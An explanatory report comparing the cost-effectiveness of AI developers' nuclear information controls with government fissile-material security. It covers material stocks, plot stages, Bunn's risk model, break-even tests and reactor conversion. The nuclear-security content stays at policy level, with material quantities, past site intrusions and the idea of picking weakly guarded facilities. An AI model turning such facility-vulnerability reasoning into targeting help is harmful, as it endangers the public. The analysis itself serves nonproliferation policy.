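# Cost-effectiveness of AI information controls and fissile material security against nuclear terrorism

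## What stands between a terrorist group and a nuclear bomb?

Nuclear terrorism is the use, or threatened use, of nuclear or radioactive material to kill, damage or coerce. The term covers attacks with stolen weapons, "dirty bombs" that scatter radioactive material, sabotage of power plants, and improvised nuclear devices (bombs a group builds itself from material a state has made), according to *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a review of US strategy by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. An improvised device detonated in a major city could kill tens or hundreds of thousands of people. The Academies knew of no terrorist group that had obtained one.

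Two kinds of spending aim to keep terrorist groups from getting a nuclear bomb. Governments pay to remove, replace and guard the uranium and plutonium that a bomb needs, and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) runs most of the American programmes. More recently, AI developers have also paid for AI information controls, which limit the nuclear help that a model gives. A developer trains the model to refuse some requests, runs a classifier (a separate AI system that labels a conversation as harmful or benign), and runs nuclear evaluations, which test how much the model knows or could help with. The concern behind these controls is uplift, the extra ability to do harm that a person gets from a model beyond what public sources already give.

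Comparing the two kinds of spending starts with a fairly old question: at which point is a plot most likely to fail?

### Why a group has to steal its material

Fissile material can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, in which a nucleus splits and releases energy and a few neutrons that split other nuclei. The main fissile materials used in bombs are highly enriched uranium (HEU) and separated plutonium, neither of which occurs naturally in useful amounts. Only 0.7 percent of mined uranium is U-235, the isotope that sustains the reaction. Nearly all the rest is U-238, which is chemically almost identical, so a state that wants HEU needs an enrichment plant to separate them. Plutonium forms inside reactors when U-238 absorbs neutrons. It comes out mixed with intensely radioactive waste, and separating it also requires an industrial plant.

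In *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction* (2006), Matthew Bunn and Anthony Wier, both then at Harvard, call it virtually inconceivable that a terrorist group could produce highly enriched uranium or plutonium on its own. Producing these materials took more than 90 percent of the budget of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first nuclear bombs. There is little dispute on this point, and the National Academies also consider production plants beyond the reach of non-state groups.

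Highly enriched uranium (HEU) is uranium in which 20 percent or more is U-235. It is so weakly radioactive that smuggled HEU is very hard to detect. Separated plutonium is easier to detect, somewhat harder to handle, and harder to build into a bomb. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), the world held about 1,240 tonnes of unirradiated HEU at the start of 2025. About 1,100 tonnes of that was in weapons or available for them, and only about 4 tonnes was in states without nuclear weapons. Of the 570 tonnes of separated plutonium, about 430 tonnes was not available for weapons, and much of that was civilian stock in Britain, France, Russia and Japan. For planning purposes, the International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of HEU, about 0.002 percent of the world's stock, or 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for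 one device.

A third material, high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), contains between 5 and 20 percent U-235, which puts it below the threshold for HEU. Some writers start the range at 10 percent. HALEU can replace HEU in research reactors, and many advanced power reactors would run on it. *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (Lyman, 2025) puts the amounts those power reactors would use at hundreds of kilograms to tens of tonnes. The 20 percent threshold is more a convention than a sharp physical boundary. Bunn and Wier note that the quantity needed for a bomb climbs rapidly below it, which makes HALEU much less useful to a thief than HEU, though not worthless. The size of that difference is contested. Lyman and four co-authors argued in the journal *Science* in 2024 that HALEU can be used directly in weapons, and his employer, the Union of Concerned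 Scientists, publicised the finding in *Analysis Published in Science* (2024). The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, disputed the article in an open letter.

### The stages of a plot

Unless it steals a finished weapon, a terrorist group has to acquire fissile material, move it, build a device and deliver it. Different measures act at different stages. Highly enriched uranium (HEU) minimization means ending civilian uses of HEU and removing or diluting existing stocks. Reactor conversion changes a research reactor or isotope plant so that it no longer needs HEU. Material protection upgrades add or improve guards, barriers, sensors, accounting and insider controls at sites that still hold fissile material.

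| Stage | What governments do | Where AI information controls act |
|---|---|---|
| Acquire material | HEU minimization, reactor conversion, material protection upgrades | Limits on help with planning against a facility |
| Move it | Radiation detectors, border control, police and intelligence work | Little direct role |
| Build a device | Police and intelligence work | Limits on help with weapons science and engineering |
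| Deliver it | Detectors, intelligence, emergency search teams | Little direct role |

Governments put most of their effort into the top of the table because material is hard to recover once it is loose. In *The Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, his testimony to a US Senate committee, Bunn (2008) said that nearly everything then favours the smuggler, because borders are long, the volume of legitimate traffic is enormous, and the radiation is easy to shield. He cited a Russian man whom Georgian police arrested in 2006 with some 100 grams of 89 percent enriched HEU, and who said he had kilograms more to sell. Almost all the stolen HEU and plutonium that authorities had seized over the years had never been missed by its owners, which suggests weaknesses at the first stage too. In November 2007, four armed men spent 45 minutes inside the perimeter of South Africa's Pelindaba site, which stored hundreds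 of kilograms of weapon-grade HEU, and left through the hole they had cut in the fence. Bunn added that nobody knew whether they had come for the uranium.

AI information controls appear in two rows of the table, and the first is easy to overlook if one pictures only a chatbot explaining bomb physics. In 2025, Sarah Case Lackner and Zaheed Kara of the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation ran discussions between AI developers and nuclear security specialists. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025) reports that participants expected AI to help attackers most in choosing a weakly protected facility and planning an attack on it, because a model can pull together public documents too numerous and technical for most people to digest. Some participants doubted that this was new, since older software can also sift large amounts of data.

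### Is it material or knowledge that stops them?

Bunn and Wier argue that a terrorist group cannot make fissile material, so it has to steal it or buy stolen material. They argue that a capable and well-organised group with enough material might well manage to build a crude bomb, so getting the material is the step that most limits success. Making the other steps easier changes little while the material remains hard to get.

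Bunn and Wier argue that Iraq's failure to build a bomb, despite spending billions, doesn't show that a small terrorist group would fail too, because Iraq spent those billions on producing nuclear material, a step that a group with stolen material would skip. They also think sceptics wrongly have a military weapon in mind, which must be safe, reliable and fit for a missile or an aircraft, whereas a terrorist group needs only one crude device that could travel by truck or boat.

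The claim that building a bomb is feasible relies on official studies. In 1977 the Office of Technology Assessment, a research arm of the US Congress, concluded that a small group with no access to classified literature could possibly design and build a crude device. In the 1960s the government asked young physicists with no weapons background to design a bomb from unclassified sources, and they produced a workable design. Senator Joseph Biden recounted that the US weapons laboratories once built a device for his committee from parts that, except for the nuclear material, anyone could buy legally.

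These exercises are weaker evidence than they seem that a terrorist group could build a bomb. The physicists produced only a design. The people who assembled the device for the Senate worked at the laboratories that design America's arsenal, so their success shows that the parts are available, but not much about what an amateur could do with them. Nobody has put an untrained group in a workshop with real material, and the 1977 conclusion was qualified with "possibly". The 90 percent figure compares producing the material with everything else in a state's programme. A thief skips production, so the figure cannot show how the remaining difficulty divides between stealing the material and building the bomb.

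More recent authors mostly agree with Bunn and Wier. Lackner and Kara call access to material the main bottleneck for a non-state group, and *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), from the AI industry's safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, calls it the "principal bottleneck". The National Academies find that expertise is not the most significant barrier, though they also call construction challenging and expect an improvised device to be unreliable, with a low and unpredictable yield. These sources are not fully independent. Lackner and Kara cite Bunn and Wier's 2006 paper for the feasibility of a crude device, as do the Academies in their chapter on HEU and plutonium, and the Forum funded the workshops that led to the Vienna paper. Their agreement is still some evidence, but it seems closer to one good argument that many knowledgeable people find convincing than to several independent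 findings.

The opposing argument is that building a bomb takes skill that published information does not provide. Thomas Schelling, the economist and nuclear strategist, wrote in a passage that appeared in The Dish's *Why Don't Terrorists Have Nukes?* (2011) that anyone can find out how a Chevrolet or an MRI scanner is made, but that does not make either easy to make. Sociologists call this kind of skill tacit knowledge, the practical know-how and judgement that documents do not convey. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued from the historical record and designers' recollections that nuclear weapons depend heavily on it. They wrote in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller against joining Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's design laboratory, because designing the bomb would be too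 easy, but the laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff.

Michael Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* in 2013, describes further cases. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, opened in 1952 with full access to Los Alamos's written knowledge, but its first two tests fizzled. If press reports are right, China gave Pakistan a bomb blueprint and enough HEU for two weapons in 1982, but this barely sped up Pakistan's programme. The Pakistan case is the most awkward for Bunn and Wier, because Pakistan supposedly had the material.

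They can reply that each of these cases differs from a terrorist group building one crude bomb. Los Alamos was building a bomb for the first time, Livermore was trying novel designs, and Pakistan was building a state's deterrent. Dennis himself writes about states, and concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a programme and raises its cost without stopping it. But delay probably hurts a hidden cell more than a government, because a state can absorb failed attempts over several years, while a cell risks discovery the whole time and may have material for only one try.

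The record of terrorist attempts is thin and fits either view. Al Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo were the best-financed groups to seek a bomb, and Bunn and Wier found no sign that either had assembled the skills to build one. Al Qaeda reportedly judged its in-house effort to make nerve gas a waste of money. A 2006 review essay, also titled *Nuclear Terrorism*, calls the danger of terrorists building a bomb from scratch "greatly exaggerated" but insists that it is not negligible. A writer for HSToday, a homeland security publication, suggests that terrorists probably concluded they couldn't build a bomb, and that better security deterred them from trying to get material. If so, the two barriers are linked, since a group that does not expect to be able to build a bomb has little reason to steal the uranium.

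On balance material looks like the higher barrier. Skill looks like a real second one, and nobody knows how high it is.

### From the barrier to the budget

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that because material is the bottleneck, it may make more sense to concentrate on testing and strengthening security at nuclear sites than on what AI models can do. This would also leave more of the work to people outside the AI industry. The recommendation may well be right, but it does not follow from material being the bottleneck.

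Cutting a group's chance of getting enough material by a given percentage lowers the risk of a bomb as much as cutting its chance of building a working device by the same percentage, however unequal the two barriers are. As an invented example that ignores the other stages, suppose a group has a 1 in 100 chance of getting the material and then a 1 in 2 chance of building a device that works. The plot succeeds 1 time in 200. A guard programme that halves the first chance brings this to 1 in 400, and so does anything that halves the second. The funder therefore needs to know what each cut costs. Bunn published a fuller mathematical model of the risk in 2006.

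The binding barrier does, however, limit how much worse things can get. With these numbers, even perfect technical advice could only double the risk, from 1 in 200 to 1 in 100. Now suppose the tacit-knowledge writers are right and the chance of building a working device is 1 in 20. The risk then starts at only 1 in 2,000, but perfect advice that really replaced skill could multiply it by twenty. The ceiling is still 1 in 100, because that is the chance of getting the material. So the evidence that nuclear terrorism is less likely today also implies that AI information controls could prevent a larger increase in risk, provided that models can supply the missing skill, which would need to be measured. The ceiling also holds only if AI doesn't help with the first stage, getting the material. If Lackner and Kara's participants are right about planning against facilities, a model could help a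 group do that too.

The cost of reducing a risk further depends on what earlier spending has already achieved. Average cost-effectiveness is the total risk reduction so far divided by the total money spent. Marginal cost-effectiveness is the further reduction from the next unit of money or attention. For example, if a house has a 10 percent yearly chance of a burglary, a $100 lock on the front door might lower that to 4 percent, and a second $100 lock on the same door might lower it to 3.9 percent. Together the locks remove 6.1 percentage points for $200, which is an excellent average, but the second lock removes only 0.1 points. If a $20 latch on a back window would remove 0.5 points, it is 25 times as cost-effective as the second lock, even though burglars mostly prefer the door.

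Fissile material security has improved a lot since Bunn and Wier counted more than forty countries with weapons-usable material. In 2024, the National Academies counted 22 that still held a kilogram or more. The two counts may use different thresholds, but many of the easier removals have clearly happened, and most of the remaining HEU belongs to weapons programmes that foreign money cannot simply buy out. The next dollar spent on fissile material security could therefore achieve much less than the average one, or more if a poorly guarded site that had been closed to outside help opened up.

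## How is the value of preventing nuclear terrorism calculated?

To compare measures such as reactor guards and chatbot classifiers, analysts multiply how much each one lowers the chance of a nuclear attack by the damage an attack would do. If an attack would cost $4 trillion and has a 1 percent chance of happening in a given year, the expected loss is $40 billion, and a measure that cuts the chance by a tenth is worth up to $4 billion a year. Nearly all the disagreement is about the numbers used in this calculation, especially the probability of an attack.

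### Bunn's model

*A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn 2006) starts with the number of terrorist groups that want a nuclear weapon and have some chance of success. Each group has a yearly probability of seriously attempting to acquire a weapon or the material for one. An attempt follows one of four routes, each with its own chance of working. The model then includes the chance that the group turns what it has acquired into a working device, the chance that it delivers and detonates the device, and the cost of the attack.

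In Bunn's worked example there are two groups, and each has a 0.3 chance of making an attempt in a given year, so there are 0.6 attempts a year on average. The routes have these values:

| Route | Chance a group chooses it | Chance it succeeds | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 20% |
| Theft by insiders | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 45% |
| Black market purchase | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 30% |
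| Supply by a state | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 5% |

The products add up to 0.20, so an attempt has a one in five chance of yielding a weapon or enough material for one. Bunn puts the chance of making a working device at 0.4 and the chance of delivering and detonating it at 0.7. An attempt therefore ends in an explosion with probability 0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7, or 0.056. With 0.6 attempts a year, the yearly probability of an attack somewhere in the world is:

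1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6 = 0.034

A 3.4 percent annual probability of an attack implies a 29 percent probability of at least one attack over ten years, calculated as 1 − (1 − 0.034)^10. Bunn sets the cost of an attack at $4 trillion, which covers the destruction and part of the economic and political aftermath. The expected loss is therefore $1.17 trillion per decade, or $117 billion a year. Multiplying 3.4 percent by $4 trillion gives a slightly higher $136 billion a year, because the ten-year calculation counts at most one attack.

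Bunn calls these values plausible and invites readers to substitute their own, but several look high. He counts three to six known acquisition attempts in the fifteen years before 2006, or a yearly chance of 10 to 20 percent for each of two groups. The example uses 30 percent, which allows for many undetected attempts. Using 15 percent instead lowers the ten-year risk from 29 to 16 percent. Bunn also concedes that the black market figure may seem too high, given how many sellers have offered worthless goods, and that there is no evidence that any group has asked a state for a bomb.

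No group has got as far as building or delivering a device, so there are no past cases from which to estimate the chances of either. If the writers who stress tacit knowledge are right, and the chance of building a working device is more like 1 in 20 than 4 in 10, the ten-year risk is about 4 percent.

The model is mainly useful for showing what a policy would be worth if it worked as hoped. Bunn finds that if better security halved the success rate of outsider and insider theft, cut black market success by 40 percent, and discouraged a fifth of attempts, the ten-year risk would fall from 29 to 14 percent. The yearly risk would fall from 3.4 to about 1.5 percent, which is worth roughly $76 billion a year if an attack costs $4 trillion.

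Bunn also models a counterterrorism policy that eliminates a fifth of the groups and makes the rest 40 percent less likely to succeed, and reports that the risk falls to 9.4 percent. But he mistakenly applies the 40 percent cut to the yearly probability (0.034) instead of the probability per attempt (0.056). The correct figure is about 15 percent, which makes the two policies about equally effective, whereas the published figures favour counterterrorism. Bunn assumed the size of the effect in both cases, so neither result is evidence that a real programme could achieve it.

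### The break-even test

Government officials rarely know how much a measure will reduce the risk, so it's often easier to ask how much it would have to reduce the risk to be worth its price. *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (Mueller and Stewart, 2014) offers a way to calculate this with only four variables: the cost of a successful attack, its likelihood, the share of the risk that the measure removes, and the cost of the measure. Mueller, a political scientist, and Stewart, a civil engineer, both think the United States spends far too much on counterterrorism.

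Call the yearly probability of an attack p, the loss from one attack L, the share of the risk removed r, and the yearly cost of the measure C. The benefit is p × L × r. The measure breaks even when this equals C, so the break-even risk reduction is:

r = C / (p × L)

With Bunn's numbers, p × L is $136 billion, so a programme that costs $1 billion a year pays for itself if it removes 0.74 percent of the risk (0.85 percent with the $117 billion figure). If the required reduction, r, exceeds 100 percent, even a measure that eliminated the risk would need other benefits to pay for itself.

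Mueller and Stewart usually run the formula in reverse to find how many attacks would justify a given level of spending. They estimate that American spending on domestic counterterrorism rose by $75 billion a year after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and generously assume that the increase halved the risk. For the increase to be justified, there would have to be 300 attacks a year without any security measures, each like the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. They find this implausible and conclude that the increase was too large.

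In Mueller and Stewart's table, if a nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station in New York would cost $5 trillion, the same $75 billion increase in US spending breaks even when there would otherwise be 0.03 such attacks a year, or one every 33 years. Bunn's estimate of 3.4 percent a year is equivalent to one every 29 years. A reader who accepted Bunn's probability could therefore use Mueller and Stewart's own method to justify the entire increase by the nuclear risk alone, although Bunn's figure covers the whole world and the spending figure covers only the United States. Mueller and Stewart do not reach this conclusion because they consider the probability very small.

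The size of the loss matters much less to the dispute than the probability of an attack, because estimates of the loss differ only by a factor of roughly five. Mueller and Stewart give $1 trillion for a bomb at an important port and $5 trillion for one in Manhattan. *Nuclear Attack a Worst-Case Reality?*, a 2008 Washington Times article by the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, cites an estimate by RAND, a research organisation, of more than $3 trillion in indirect costs from a bomb at the port of Long Beach. American agencies often value a life at $6 to $7 million, so 200,000 deaths alone would come to about $1.3 trillion.

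Official bodies have rarely done such calculations. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Terror, Security, and Money*, searched the reports of the US Department of Homeland Security and found only one published estimate of how much a measure reduced risk. The reports described the likelihood of an attack only with adjectives such as "high" and "imminent". A 2010 review by the National Research Council concluded that most of the department's risk analyses, apart from those for natural disasters, warranted only low confidence.

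The cost C and the risk reduction r should be those of a proposed addition to the budget rather than of the whole programme, since the next dollar often reduces risk by less than the average one. Mueller and Stewart cite a study of shopping centres in which the cheapest measure, asking people to report suspicious packages, cut the risk by 60 percent, while costly bag searches at the entrances cut it by 15 percent.

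### What would securing the material be worth?

Weinzierl (2004), in *The Cost of Living*, applied similar reasoning to nuclear material to estimate the most that the United States should be willing to pay to reduce the risk of an attack. He assumed that an attack would cost $1 trillion, that its yearly probability was 0.5 percent, and that public investments should earn 5 percent a year. A programme that cut the yearly probability to 0.25 percent would then be worth about $80 billion.

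Weinzierl's figure is a lump sum for a permanent reduction in risk, so it is not directly comparable to a yearly budget. Half of 0.5 percent of $1 trillion is $2.5 billion a year. At a 5 percent discount rate, receiving that amount every year forever is worth $50 billion, so Weinzierl's higher figure must include something else. Losses that grow with the economy by about 2 percent a year would explain the difference.

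The estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. The programme is worth about $170 billion if an attack would cost $2 trillion, but only $30 billion if the probability falls to 0.4 percent. Weinzierl concluded that the benefits of an effort several times larger than the one needed in the former Soviet Union could still comfortably exceed its cost. At the time, each house of Congress was proposing less than $100 million for securing material outside that region.

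Weinzierl's argument was persuasive when so much material was badly guarded and budgets were so small. But it sets an upper limit on what is worth spending, and he assumed that the risk would be halved, just as Bunn assumed his reductions. A programme that costs $10 billion and achieves nothing is a bad buy even if success would have been worth $80 billion. The argument also dates from 2004, before governments had carried out many of the easier removals of material.

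### Equal cuts at different stages

Bunn's equation bears out the rule that equal percentage cuts at different stages lower the risk about equally. When the yearly probability of an attack is small, it is very nearly:

attempts per year × chance of acquiring material × chance of building a device × chance of delivering it

With Bunn's numbers, halving the chance of building a device lowers the yearly probability of nuclear terrorism from 3.4 to 1.69 percent, and halving the number of attempts lowers it to 1.71 percent. Bunn notes this small difference, which arises because the number of attempts is an exponent in the full equation.

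This rule applies only to whole stages. The calculation adds the probabilities of the four acquisition routes before multiplying by the probabilities of the other stages, so reducing the probability of one route lowers the total risk in proportion to that route's share of the acquisition risk. In Bunn's example, outsider theft makes up 20 percent of the acquisition risk, so a taller fence that halved its success rate would lower the total risk by 10 percent. A better system for watching employees that halved the success rate of insider theft would lower the total risk by 22.5 percent.

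The same equation can include the effect of AI. If advice from a model raised a group's chance of building a working device from 0.4 to 0.5, the yearly probability would rise from 3.4 to about 4.3 percent. A control that reliably withheld the advice would prevent that increase. If the model also helped the group plan a theft, a second factor would rise, and the two increases would multiply.

### Why protecting most sites may achieve little

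The multiplication rule treats each chance of success as fixed, but it depends on which targets attackers choose. Bunn argues that the sites and transport routes with the weakest security dominate the risk of theft, because thieves are more likely to pick them and more likely to succeed there. Bunn assumes that a few groups make a few attempts, whereas earlier models gave every site a fixed chance of theft or made the risk proportional to the quantity of material. Under Bunn's assumption, a site with enough material for a thousand bombs poses little more risk than one with enough for ten, so the number of tonnes removed or guarded is a poor measure of how much the risk falls.

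The value of securing a site depends on whether a group planning a theft knows which sites are weak. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that there are ten sites, and a theft would succeed 30 percent of the time at three of them and 5 percent of the time at the other seven. A group that picks a site at random succeeds 12.5 percent of the time. If a government brings two of the three weak sites up to the standard of the rest, this falls to 7.5 percent, a cut of 40 percent. But a group that knows which sites are weak goes to the third one and still succeeds 30 percent of the time, so for that group the first two upgrades achieve nothing. Fixing the third site then cuts its chances from 30 to 5 percent.

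Real groups probably fall somewhere between the two. Bunn points out that terrorists may not know which sites hold usable material or how well guarded they are, and can operate more easily in some countries than in others, so a weak site in Canada is less dangerous than an equally weak one in Pakistan. The result also weakens incentives, since a country that believes the threat comes from thefts elsewhere has less reason to pay for its own guards.

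The same reasoning applies to AI models, perhaps more strongly, because a group may get only one try at a theft but can put the same question to many models in an afternoon. If one developer's model refuses and an equally capable one answers, the refusal achieves almost nothing. The model that answers might be open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it without the developer's controls. If it is less capable than the model that refused, the refusal still has some value, depending on how much worse the available help is.

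Bunn warns that attackers may also respond to better defences by recruiting more people or buying better weapons, and that defending against large, well-trained teams is expensive. Or they may switch to a different kind of attack. *Quantitative Methodology for Assessing State-Level Nuclear Security Measures* (Myers, 2012), a doctoral dissertation at Texas A&M University, includes this switching in the calculation. Each terrorist group is given a set of motives, fears and abilities, and chooses whichever option offers it the most: a stolen weapon, an improvised nuclear device, a dirty bomb or sabotage of a nuclear facility. The state then upgrades its defences, and the group chooses again. A computer program then looks for the upgrades that reduce the state's total risk the most.

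Myers applied this to three hypothetical states. A state with few important targets did best by protecting those targets. A state with many did better to consider measures that work against several threats, such as intercepting smugglers, along with security at the source. As a state got better at recovering stolen material, sabotage became more attractive relative to theft and became the state's main nuclear terrorism risk.

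For states that held material usable in a bomb, the results were also extremely sensitive to the terrorists' ability to build a device, which AI help might change. Myers advises these states to spend money on learning more about that ability, or to hold less of the material.

These results don't account for cost. Myers designed the method to include it but found too little real data on what security measures cost and achieve, so the program ranks upgrades only by how much risk they remove. He also had no real security problems to test the program on, so he could only check that its behaviour looked sensible. His work is better evidence for how attackers might shift between targets than for any particular security budget.

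### How far apart are the estimates of probability?

*Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (Downes and Hobbs, 2017) found that experts' estimates of the yearly probability of an attack spanned nine orders of magnitude, from one in three billion to more than one in two, though both extremes need qualification.

At the upper end, Allison wrote in 2004 that a terrorist nuclear attack within a decade was "more likely than not". In *Nuclear Terrorism: Did We Beat the Odds or Change Them?* (2018), he recalls betting $51 against his colleagues' $49 that an attack would happen before the end of 2014, a bet he was happy to lose. Spread over ten years, a 51 percent chance is about 6.9 percent a year. Richard Garwin, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, gave a higher estimate. In testimony to Congress quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Dick & Matt on the P(Terror Farm)* (2007), he put the chance of a nuclear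 explosion in an American or European city at "maybe 20 percent per year".

Mueller is at the lower end. Allison, in a reply to sceptics published by Harvard's Belfer Center, quotes him as saying that the likelihood of a terrorist bomb "seems to be vanishingly small". Kwok describes the reasoning behind this view in a University of Ottawa paper. A plot has to get through twenty steps, and failure at any of them ends it. If the chance of success at each step is one in three, the chance of passing all twenty is about one in 3.5 billion, which is probably where the famous number comes from. If so, it is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, not the chance of an attack in a given year.

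Moderate changes to the probability of each step greatly change the result of such a calculation. If each of the twenty steps has a 50 percent chance of success, the plot succeeds about one time in a million. If each has a 90 percent chance, it succeeds 12 percent of the time. Two analysts who agree on the list of steps but differ this much about each one would reach estimates more than 100,000 times apart.

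Most experts who have given a figure are closer to Bunn's estimate than to Mueller's. In late 2004 and early 2005, Senator Richard Lugar surveyed 85 specialists in weapons proliferation and national security. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Baxter, Booker and Scouras, 2024) collects what others wrote about the results. On average, respondents put the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years at 29.2 percent, and the median was 20 percent. For five years, the average was 16.4 percent and the median was 10 percent. About 62 percent of respondents gave a ten-year probability between 10 and 50 percent.

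The survey's average is almost identical to Bunn's result. Bunn says this is a coincidence, although people sometimes cite the two figures as confirming each other. The survey asked about any nuclear attack, including one by a government, though 79 percent of respondents thought terrorists were more likely to carry one out. The median is a better summary of the answers than the average, because a few very high answers pull an average up.

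In comments that Baxter and colleagues gathered, one group of analysts noted that the respondents were not a random sample of experts. Carl Bialik of the Wall Street Journal argued that arms experts are naturally biased towards overstating a risk that makes their expertise more valuable. Both criticisms seem fair, and asking more people from the same field would not address either.

The years since then provide a modest test of these forecasts. If Garwin's 20 percent a year had held since 2007, the chance of reaching late 2026 without an attack would be less than 2 percent, so his figure was almost certainly too high for most of that time. Allison repeated his better-than-even forecast for the decade to the end of 2024, and again no attack occurred. He had already pointed out that a coin weighted slightly towards heads can easily land tails twice, and two decades without an attack do not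 refute him, since the chance of that was about 24 percent on his odds.

The chance of no nuclear terrorist attack over this period was 50 percent under Bunn's estimate and close to 100 percent under the sceptics'. The lack of an attack therefore favours the sceptics by only about two to one, which is too weak to settle the disagreement. Removals of fissile material, better guards and the campaign against al-Qaeda may also have lowered the risk during this period.

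The table gives these estimates as yearly rates and shows what each would imply for a programme costing $1 billion a year, assuming Bunn's $4 trillion loss in each case. Bunn attributes the 1 percent per decade figure to some analysts.

| Estimate | Yearly probability | Expected yearly loss | Break-even risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garwin | 20% | $800 billion | 0.13% |
| Allison | 6.9% | $275 billion | 0.36% |
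| Bunn | 3.4% | $136 billion | 0.74% |
| Lugar survey (median) | 2.2% | $88 billion | 1.1% |
| Weinzierl | 0.5% | $20 billion | 5% |
| 1 percent per decade | 0.1% | $4 billion | 25% |
| Mueller, read as yearly | 1 in 3 billion | $1,300 | Impossible |

On the estimates from Garwin's down to Weinzierl's, the programme has to remove at most 5 percent of the risk to justify its cost. If the risk is 1 percent per decade, the programme has to remove a quarter of it, which is a demanding standard for one programme among many. On the estimate in the last line, no government spending on guards would be justified.

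### Do such numbers mean anything?

Downes and Hobbs think the whole exercise is misleading. An insurer can estimate how often young men crash their cars because there are thousands of crashes to count. When there is nothing to count, an analyst can still state a degree of belief, but a sound judgement has to be calibrated against similar events, and nuclear terrorism has almost none. Downes and Hobbs call it a "virtual risk", a term from the risk scholar John Adams, and put it in the same category as an invasion by hostile aliens. A more skilled analyst couldn't make up for the missing knowledge about the world.

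They also object to Bunn's use of an event tree, a type of model that engineers developed for systems such as nuclear reactors. Reactor parts such as pumps fail at a steady rate, but terrorists change their plans when defenses improve. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but terrorists took more hostages and attempted more assassinations, and the number of deaths stayed about the same. The analyst also has to enter the probability that a group will, for example, try the black market, when the model should be used to predict that choice.

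These are good objections to treating 29 percent as a measurement, and Bunn largely agrees with them. He writes that nobody can reliably calculate the size of the risk, and he offers the model as a way to make assumptions explicit and compare policies. Downes and Hobbs accept that use. They would like groups of experts to work through such models together, find where they disagree, and research those points.

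Modellers also have answers to the technical objections. In the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), analysts make the probability of each step conditional on the steps before it and revise it as new information arrives. A group that has completed the first ten of Mueller's twenty steps is evidently competent and well organised, so it is more likely to complete the eleventh than a group picked at random. Multiplying twenty low, independent probabilities will therefore underestimate the risk. According to a 2023 National Academies volume, analysts who leave out whole classes of scenario will also underestimate it. Myers's simulated terrorists choose their own targets, which partly answers the objection that modellers feed in terrorists' decisions.

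None of this fills the gap in the data. Conditional probabilities are still guesses if nobody has seen the events, and Myers had to invent his terrorists' motives. Martin Hellman, writing about the failure of nuclear deterrence, argues that even estimates accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude can be useful. That seems right here when the answer is clear by a wide margin. If a measure would break even at a probability a thousand times lower than anyone believes, its buyer can ignore the dispute over the probability. But if it breaks even at 0.5 percent a year, the buyer has to decide which estimates to believe.

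Choosing between two measures is easier than deciding whether either is worth buying, because the choice doesn't depend on the probability of an attack or the loss it would cause. Suppose one programme removes 2 percent of the risk for $100 million and another removes 1 percent for $20 million. The second removes two and a half times as much risk per dollar, whether the yearly probability of an attack is 3 percent or 3 in a million. This works only if both percentages refer to the same total risk. Someone comparing a 50 percent cut in outsider theft with a 5 percent cut in the chance of building a device still needs to know how much of the risk comes from outsiders, which is hard to estimate, but less so than the probability of a nuclear attack.

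## What does it cost to remove highly enriched uranium and convert reactors, and what has it achieved?

Once a site has no highly enriched uranium (HEU), none can be stolen from it. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) calls this permanent threat reduction, because nobody has to keep paying for guards. NNSA funds the work mainly through two budget lines. For fiscal 2026, Congress gave $143.2 million to the line for reactor conversion and uranium supply, and $37.7 million to the line for removing and eliminating material abroad. In the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, NNSA asks for $117.8 million and $68.9 million respectively for fiscal 2027. The total would rise slightly, from about $181 million to $187 million.

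### How conversion, removal and downblending work

Research reactors make neutrons for experiments, materials tests and medical isotopes. Most date from the 1960s and 1970s, when the technology required HEU, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights work to convert research reactors*. The replacement fuel is often high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) at 19.75 percent U-235. Each gram of this uranium contains much less U-235 than a gram of HEU, so the new fuel must hold more uranium in the same space for the reactor to perform as before.

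Many reactors could convert to a suitable fuel that already existed. For reactors without one, NNSA's *Qualification of New LEU Fuels for Research Reactors* describes a much longer process. Engineers design a fuel, irradiate samples of it in a test reactor, and submit the results to a regulator in qualification reports. After approval, a factory must make the fuel in quantity, and each operator must show that its reactor will run safely with it.

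The Kyoto University Critical Assembly is a small and very flexible Japanese research facility with three cores, one of which could take a standard fuel while the other two needed a new one. According to NNSA's *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025), a Korean institute made the alloy powder for the new fuel, and a French manufacturer worked out how to press it, clad it and produce hundreds of units. The project began in the late 2000s, according to NNSA's account when the first core was finished, and the last two cores were converted in 2025. The facility had stopped operating in 2021 and, as of December 2025, was still waiting for the Japanese regulator's permission to restart.

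Removing the old fuel is a separate job from converting the reactor. NNSA helps the host country get permits, stabilise and pack the material, and ship it, and may offer low-enriched fuel or other incentives in return. When the US and Japanese governments agreed to convert Japan's last HEU-fuelled reactor, at Kindai University, NNSA said the reactor's HEU would go to the United States for downblending or disposal.

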